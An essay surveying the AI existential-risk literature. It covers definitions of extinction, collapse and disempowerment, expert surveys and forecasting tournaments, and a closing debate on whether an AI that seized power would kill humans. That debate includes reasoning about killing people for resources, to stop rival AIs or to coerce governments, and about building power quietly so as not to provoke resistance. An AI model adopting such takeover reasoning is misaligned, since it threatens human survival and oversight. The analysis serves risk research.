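# Human extinction and civilisational collapse in the AI risk literature, and what a surviving population would need

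## What counts as extinction, collapse and loss of control

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Scientists and philosophers have long discussed how asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war or disease might cause it, and they have since added artificial intelligence to the list. AI systems more capable than people might come to pursue aims incompatible with human survival, or they might help a person or a state do something just as destructive.

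The literature on AI risk also covers outcomes that people could survive. A civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the government, industry, food, water and power systems that support the present population, with people still alive. In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. People might afterwards die, live on under the AI's control, or win power back.

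In everyday talk, people lump extinction, collapse and loss of control together as "doom", and careful writers sometimes do the same. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about a 2022 forecasting contest, reports that specialists mostly gave higher chances of "doom" than generalist forecasters did. The contest had asked separately about an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years and one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Up to seven billion people could survive the first event, so a probability of "doom" means very little unless we know which event the speaker had in mind.

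### Existential catastrophe

Most of this literature relies on the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined it by sorting dangers by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover ("endurable") or not ("terminal"). Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years don't qualify because humanity could eventually recover from either, though Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

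A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divided existential risks into four classes, only one of which requires human extinction. The classes depend on whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. In the first class, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity. In the second, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, it reaches maturity in a dismal form that cannot be repaired. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good condition but later ruins its own prospects.

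Collapse comes under stagnation, either because civilisation never recovers or because it recovers and collapses again indefinitely. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, such as one following a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they would not. This is hard to explain for most disasters, because the disaster ends and the survivors can start rebuilding. An AI that kept operating and stopped the survivors from rebuilding would explain a permanent collapse. This difference is a large part of why evidence from wars and pandemics should be applied to AI only with care.

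*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It can take three forms: human extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is permanently in a terrible state.

Bostrom and Ord define "humanity" slightly differently, and the difference matters for AI. Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species coincides with what is worth valuing. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord preferred "humanity or our rightful heirs", pointing out that Bostrom's wording would technically include a new intelligent species that happened to evolve after people had died out. The heirs might be digital, so long as they could fulfil the potential that humans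 have.

Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if artificial minds replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. So an AI could in principle kill every human being and, on some definitions, cause human extinction without causing an existential catastrophe. An estimate of the risk of extinction is therefore not automatically an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, even in the case where the two seem most obviously to coincide.

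Greaves also points out that nobody living shortly after a takeover could be certain it was permanent. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has secretly made unbreakable, while the population still organises a resistance and reasonably hopes for the best. If the label "existential catastrophe" depends on how things actually turn out, people could live in such a catastrophe for generations without being able to tell.

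Greaves leans towards a definition that uses expected value instead, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On this view, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The cut-off is arbitrary; Greaves suggests 90% and calls 50% reasonable too. Suppose a war left its survivors a 5% chance of ever rebuilding (an invented figure), and nearly all the value of the future depended on their rebuilding. The war would count as an existential catastrophe from the day it happened, even if the survivors did later rebuild.

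### Three endpoints, and why one does not give you another

For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, work with three endpoints:

- Human extinction, in the strict biological sense. A catastrophe that kills billions falls short of it if anyone is left.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse, which other writers call unrecoverable collapse. People may survive, but they have lost for good the capacity to keep or restore a viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions or technologies.
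- Permanent disempowerment. Humanity loses any meaningful influence over the long-term future, along with every realistic way of regaining it, possibly while remaining numerous and well fed.

Extinction, collapse and loss of control each need a separate argument. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Extinction could also happen without collapse coming first, since a fast enough cause could kill everyone while the power stations were still running.

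Disempowerment may happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route, in which people and institutions hand decisions to automated systems that look more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable on its own, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course, until people have formal authority but no effective influence. People delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to take them back, so delegation alone is not evidence of disempowerment. The outcome would be existential if people permanently lost that power.

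Human extinction also brings collapse and loss of control, unless some successor carries on humanity's civilisation and influence. The three outcomes are separate in cases where people survive a collapse or a loss of control, and those are the cases worth debating.

Takeover and permanent disempowerment can also occur separately. A takeover is an event in which AI systems seize power, and humans might reverse it, making their disempowerment temporary. On the gradual route, humans could end up permanently disempowered without any system having seized power. "Loss of control" may refer to either outcome, or to a single system that its operators can no longer stop, which is a much smaller claim.

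All three endpoints are permanent, and permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish. A collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable, and failure to recover by a particular date shows only that recovery has not happened yet. Sienicki and Sienicki differ from the expected-value approach here. They treat a low estimated chance of recovery as a statement of uncertainty about what will happen, and they define the endpoint by what does happen. Their usage is stricter, and it has the advantage that a pessimistic estimate alone cannot make a collapse count as irreversible.

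### Working thresholds

Researchers who want a question with a definite answer count survivors or failed systems, because they cannot observe whether an outcome is permanent.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. Its AI question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year, according to a post by Rose Hadshar and the institute. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) describes questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that set a far looser threshold for "(near) extinction". Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 analysis of whether a collapse would lead to extinction defines collapse by what stops working and sets no death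 toll.

| Term | Threshold | Survivors, from about 8 billion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* | None | Sienicki and Sienicki |
| "Extinction" in the tournament | Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | At most 4,999 | Hadshar |
| "(Near) extinction" on Metaculus | Population down by at least 10% within 5 years and at least 95% within 25 years | At most 400 million | Tamay |
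| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead within 5 years | Fewer than 7.2 billion | Hadshar |
| Civilisational collapse | Approximately all critical systems down worldwide at once for over six months | Not specified | Rodriguez |

One of the two middle uses of "extinction" allows for 400 million survivors, 80,000 times as many as the other. That is more than the population of the United States, and even "near-extinction" is an odd term for an outcome with so many people alive.

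The tournament's figure is much closer to the literal meaning of extinction, but a catastrophe that left 4,000 people alive would still meet its definition, even if their descendants repopulated the Earth. Hadshar describes Ord's existential catastrophe as "strictly broader" than the tournament's extinction. That is nearly right, since Ord includes dystopias and permanent collapses with millions of people alive, but his definition would not cover the case of the 4,000 survivors if they rebuilt. A later survey of the same forecasters asked about "human extinction" without a threshold.

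Whether a global catastrophe has a historical precedent also depends on the time limit in the definition. Ord, in the interview, thought the Black Death may have killed one person in ten worldwide. *The Extinction Tournament* puts the toll at about a fifth but notes that the deaths were spread over a few decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history meets a five-year limit.

Rodriguez's critical systems are industrial agriculture, water transport and purification, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. Each counts as collapsed when it produces little or none of its usual output. Rodriguez deliberately leaves out traditional farming, so a world of subsistence farmers could be fully collapsed in this sense and still feed people. The definition requires nearly all of these systems to fail nearly everywhere, but the failure can be fairly short. Six months without power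 would be terrible, but it would not yet be the "large and persistent" decline that Sienicki and Sienicki mean by collapse, and it would be far from an irreversible one. Sienicki and Sienicki give no number of their own. They leave the researchers in each study to name the relevant functions, measure their loss and state what would count as restoring them.

The minimum viable population, a threshold from conservation biology, is the smallest isolated population with a given chance of surviving for a given time, such as a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Writers often leave out the chance and the time, but the number means little without them. Rodriguez defines it more loosely for humans, as the number of people needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, and puts it at between 100 and 1,000.

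Falling below the line does not make extinction inevitable. Rodriguez's example is the Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people today, whose ancestry goes back to about 350 individuals living 600 to 800 years ago. Their descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but the population still grew rapidly. The example is evidence about genetics and little else, because those 350 people lived among much larger populations with working farms and markets, which the last few hundred survivors of a global catastrophe would not have.

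### How the pieces add up

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out how the probabilities of these outcomes fit together. Written out in words, their identity is:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

"Existential" here means that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. A "catastrophe" is a civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part, and whoever calculates the probability specifies the kind of disaster. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints given such a disaster.

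The derivation takes two steps. First, the total probability of an existential outcome is the probability of one that involves the specified catastrophe plus the probability of one that does not. Second, the probability that the catastrophe happens and ends in an existential outcome is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by 1 − Q, the probability of an existential outcome given the catastrophe. Neither step assumes that any two events are independent.

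In an invented example, the chance of an AI-mediated catastrophe is 10%, the chance of avoiding every endpoint after a catastrophe is 90%, and the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, is 3%. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to an endpoint is then 10% × (100% − 90%), or 1%. Adding the 3% gives a total existential risk of 4%.

In this example, most of the risk lies in the branch without a disaster. Preparing for survival doesn't reduce that risk, so even if perfect preparation raised Q from 0.9 to 1, the total would fall only from 4% to 3%. Someone who thought catastrophe more likely and quiet disempowerment far-fetched would conclude from the same formula that most of the risk lies in the disaster branch, where preparation could greatly reduce it.

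Q depends on more than whether people survive, because survivors might never rebuild, or might live under an AI that never gives up control. Keep the invented 10% and 3%, and suppose that humans survive a catastrophe 99% of the time but remain permanently disempowered in half of those cases. Q is then about 0.5 and the total about 8%, double the earlier figure. Research on survival can therefore give an upper bound on Q but not a lower bound. It would also be a mistake to estimate the chances of avoiding each endpoint separately and multiply them, because the same cause may well decide all three. For example, an AI that prevents people from rebuilding also takes away their influence over the future.

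The identity provides no evidence about AI, since it would hold equally for asteroids or for invented numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki say it is neither a numerical estimate nor a causal demonstration. It does require anyone who offers a total to specify which catastrophe they mean, what they think happens afterwards, and whether they have left out the second term.

### Ninety-nine per cent and a hundred

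Some writers think the most important distinction in the subject is between almost everyone dying and everyone dying. The standard statement of this view is a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit supposes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

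Parfit considers the step from the 99% war to the 100% war the greater loss because it removes all the history that might have followed. The Earth should stay habitable for another billion years or so, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Counting only deaths would reverse his ranking, since with 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the last step kills another 80 million. Bostrom calculates that one billion people living on Earth for a billion years comes to 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length, which is more than a million times the number of people now alive.

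The comparison makes the moral assumption that lives prevented by extinction count for as much as lives cut short. It also assumes, as a matter of fact, that the 80 million people left after the 99% war survive and recover. If they die out within a generation, the 99% war also ends in extinction, only later. If they survive but never rebuild, much of the value that Parfit and Bostrom have in mind is still lost. On this view, the death toll is only a proxy for whether the loss is permanent, which is why Bostrom and Ord can class a disempowerment that kills nobody as existential and a recoverable war that kills billions as not.

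Critics object that this undervalues the deaths themselves. They can cite Bostrom's early paper, where he calls the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. In the later paper, he argues that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The arithmetic is correct (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8), but many people see the conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises.

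Greaves sets out where the premises are open to dispute. On a "total" view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, premature extinction is an enormous loss. On "person-affecting" views, which in their simplest form hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, it is much less clear what is lost when future people never exist, because their absence is bad for nobody. Extinction would still be terrible on such a view, because 8 billion people would die, but the last 80 million deaths would weigh about as much as any other 80 million. People who give priority to preventing suffering, or who put great weight on what humans do to animals, may doubt that extinction is bad at all. Some defences of Parfit's conclusion do not rest on adding up welfare, so rejecting the total view is not enough to reject the conclusion.

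Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that abstract definitions hide moral assumptions that most people do not share, and that these assumptions shape which risks researchers study and what they recommend. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether extinction is good or bad. The field's history gives their concern some support. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field's first wave to a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook (transhumanists hope to use technology to go beyond present human biology) and its second to longtermism, the ethical view that gives great weight to the far future.

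The separation seems workable for most questions about survival. Whether 5,000 people could feed themselves and have enough children doesn't depend on what one thinks of Parfit. Values matter when somebody has to decide how much to spend. A shelter that would keep a few thousand people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else is one of the worst purchases in public health if judged by the number of deaths it prevents, but by Parfit's reasoning it might be worth more than almost anything else a government could buy, provided the people inside could outlast the cause of the disaster and start again.

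## Surveys and forecasts of extinction from AI

The value of such a shelter depends partly on how likely extinction is. Nobody can measure this for AI, so researchers ask AI specialists, practised forecasters, officials and the public for estimates. These range from practically zero to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

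Many of the figures still cited come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent publications in six leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

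Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the same paper, describe the four questions behind that range. They first asked all participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They then gave each participant one of three more direct questions.

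| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

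The three direct questions ask about extinction and disempowerment together, so the answers don't show which of the two a respondent had in mind. An answer of 10% could mean a 10% chance that everyone dies, a 10% chance that everyone lives on with no say in the future, or some mixture of the two. Grace and colleagues point out that people gave similar answers to the general question and the direct ones. This suggests that respondents who worried about "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind, but not which one. Later writers have often left out disempowerment when citing the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, gives the researchers' mean answer as a 14.4% "extinction risk within 100 years".

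There is some evidence that the distinction between extinction and permanent disempowerment matters. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the existential risk field estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100, and the median was 25%. One of them commented that extinction itself was below 10%, while permanent disempowerment had a significant chance. The survey question did not ask for a separate probability of extinction, which is the relevant figure for anyone interested in survival.

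The wording affected the 2023 answers in other ways too. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet respondents gave it a higher median probability. Different people answered the two questions and the gap is small, so chance may explain part of it. The discrepancy was much larger when the researchers asked about timing. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and on machines being able to do every *occupation* by 2116. These forecasts are 69 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. If wording can change forecasts this much, the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk of extinction should not carry much weight.

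The results may also depend on who replied. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom about 14% responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show whether, within each group, worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones.

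Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% band before the event began, against 5% among the AI researchers. People who go to a talk on AI risk are unusually likely to be worried about it. The organisers had also altered the question slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, both of which may have contributed to the difference.

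In a larger survey than the 2023 one, researchers at University College London put an open question to over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the question as "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risks. Tech Brew (2025) dates the fieldwork to the summer of 2024 and adds that 54% saw more benefits than risks. These results need not contradict the 2023 survey, because the question was about researchers' main worries rather than the odds they would give of extinction. A researcher could put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

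### The forecasting tournament

Karger and colleagues wanted forecasts that people had considered for longer than a questionnaire allows. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams, revised them, and competed for prizes with written explanations. Since the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they scored the long-range questions partly on how well each person predicted other participants' forecasts.

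Forecasters in the tournament gave separate probabilities for extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) and catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years). Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.10–0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49–10% for the AI experts, but they measure only the uncertainty in each group's median that comes from its small size, not uncertainty about the future.

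The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13%. Dividing the median for extinction by this figure is a rough method, but it suggests that superforecasters saw about a one-in-six chance that such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a similar pattern for all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. Experts therefore thought catastrophe about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely, so the two groups disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen.

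Forecasts of extinction from AI differ partly because forecasters disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive at all. When superforecasters assumed that AI would match all human abilities by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction more than quadrupled, though only to about 1%.

The composition of the groups may explain some of the rest. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, for which existential risk is a central cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, which could have pulled people towards that figure. Such cues can change answers greatly. When the organisers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages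 and gave different examples for comparison.

The participants' record since then does not settle who was right. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so underestimating progress does not necessarily mean that both groups also underestimated the danger.

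The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them work through their reasons. The worried group, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. One of the researchers explained in a forum reply, collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, that "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count. The worried group also gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, so they apparently expected humanity to recover from some of these disasters.

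### Panels and polls in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of its ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the tournament, but did not estimate the chance of extinction. It considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

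| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Some forecasters doubted that the death toll would reach 10%, because they expected smaller disasters to push governments to act first.

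Getting a single figure from the table requires knowing how likely each world is. An earlier round of the panel asked experts what share of panellists would, in 2030, pick the rapid world as the closest match to reality. The average expert gave 23%, but this is not the probability of that world. The institute changed how it reported the result after readers objected.

Other recent surveys tell us more about alarm than about extinction:

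- Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, but the direction is plausible.
- In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This compares two private numbers. A respondent who would accept a 1% risk and one who would accept 30% could give the same answer.
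- About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). "Moderate" has no agreed value, and the poll came out in the middle of the September news coverage.

### The public estimates of September 2026

That coverage began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger's estimate is unusual among well-known ones because its wording excludes any survivors.

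A day later, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His quoted warning is about loss of control, which people could survive, although the headline mentions extinction.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several other estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of disaster. Axios notes that only some people who use the term mean literal extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal, quotes the original statements behind two familiar estimates, and neither speaker said "extinction".

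| Person | Estimate | What it refers to | Literal extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade | AI "could kill all humans" | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk", no figure | Irreversible loss of control | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | Not necessarily |
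| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer (in 2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not necessarily |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not stated |

Averaging the figures in this table would be meaningless because they cover different events and time periods. Amodei's event includes many disasters that people would survive, so although Amodei's figure looks compatible with Hubinger's, it should be the higher of the two if both people hold the same view of the future. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and most of the others have no stated time limit.

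### Guesses, and why people still ask for them

Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The remark is fair, because there is no record of other technological civilisations facing this risk from which to calculate a rate, as insurers do with house fires. Events will also do little to test the guesses. Human survival to 2036 would be consistent with Hubinger's estimate, which leaves a chance of survival of up to 90%, and if humans were extinct by then, nobody would be left to check it.

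The case for asking people to estimate these odds is that companies and governments already act on some view of them, even if unstated. A stated number at least lets others see that view and argue with it. Combining forecasts also reduces the effect of individual forecasters' errors. In the tournament, the median forecast on resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Combining forecasts doesn't reduce errors that all forecasters share, which may be the largest errors on a question with no precedent.

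Comparisons within a single survey are more useful than the totals. The 2026 panel's 10% may be badly wrong, but policymakers can still use the experts' judgement that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress, because the same experts answered identically worded questions about both.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the table above, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence on those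 points would probably narrow the range of estimates more than another survey of total risk would.

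## Would an AI in control keep humans alive?

Whether people could recover from a failure depends partly on what an AI would do with them once it held power. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so writers argue from what such an AI might want and what it would give up by leaving people alive. Most agree that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare people would kill everyone. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason and how strong the reason would need to be.

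### The case that everyone dies

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could kill them without any ill will because they are, in a phrase he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

An AI in control might kill people and other living things for the energy they contain. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. That energy could let an AI spread into space sooner and reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. If the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze, killing people even if the AI never attacked them. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, and Soares thinks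 it would be easier to kill them than to watch all of them indefinitely or to make every machine safe against a future rival.

Soares doubts that being useful to an AI would protect people for long, although humans keep cows alive because cows are useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and those that remain are alive because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange atoms at will could make something more useful than a human out of the same material.

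Yudkowsky and Soares later made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The central points in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt the technology. Its research leadership puts the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. That figure allows for the chance that no AI ever takes over, so their probability of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high.

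### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on the post. He agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. He also complained that Soares never asked how much the AI would gain by killing them.

An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product, which Christiano finds much more plausible than the AI enclosing the Sun. Keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down, probably by closer to a month than a year. Christiano guesses that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources in the long run.

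By Ord's figure, about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies slips out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion, which is well inside Christiano's range. Soares's point about energy also looks weak on this scale. If the figure he gives from memory is right, all the living matter on Earth holds about as much energy as the planet receives from sunlight in ten days.

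Christiano thinks most societies would spend more than $100 a year, about a trillionth of humanity's resources, on something they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. If sparing people takes so small a share of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more to its decision than the resources would. On the danger of a rival AI, another commenter pointed out that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take modest resources compared with feeding that person.

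Ryan Greenblatt extends the argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt expects that keeping humans alive would delay the AIs by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, and that they would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. In the discussion under the piece, Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause as needed while it moved people in, and then continue expanding. Leaving the Earth intact would mean a longer delay, though probably still less than a year. An AI that cared only very slightly about humans might boil the oceans and keep the survivors indoors.

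An AI might care whether humans survive because it picked up some concern for people in training, or because someone else would reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt suggests the reward could come through trade with aliens the AI might meet, or through "acausal" trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, humans who had kept control of their own AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had beaten humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

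When a commenter asked how much of the hope came from each source, Greenblatt suggested 60% from trade with aliens or simulators and 40% from kindness. Readers who find such trade far-fetched therefore have reason to be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt.

### Where slight concern would not be enough

Christiano and Greenblatt both describe cases in which a little concern would not save people:

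- The AI might be impatient. If a month's delay cost it much more than a millionth of what it valued, slight concern for people would not make up the difference. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place, because they gain less from power that arrives late and have more reason to accept a deal.
- Several AIs might be racing one another. A few days' delay costs a united civilisation almost nothing, but it could cost one competitor a large share of everything. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
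- The AI might make a mistake, or never get round to it. Human organisations hardly ever act on priorities this small, as Greenblatt notes, though an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion may be better at it.
- Killing people might help the AI to win. A relatively weak AI might carry out threats to make governments back down, or find that it could not be safe from people without killing them. It would then be weighing human lives against its whole bid for power, which is worth far more to it than a billionth of its resources.

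Some of the sharpest disagreements were about whether an AI would kill many people during a takeover. Greenblatt found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Several commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI with enough robots would need neither. Greenblatt answered that the rulers of mineral-rich states need very few of their citizens, and that an AI could often do better by building power quietly than by provoking people with a massacre.

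Coups seem weak evidence, because a general who seizes a capital still depends on farmers and power-station workers. The argument about provocation is stronger, but it applies only while people can still fight back. An AI strong enough to win but not to be secure has the most reason to kill people, and there could be several such AIs before one takes over permanently.

### Whether people would be worth keeping

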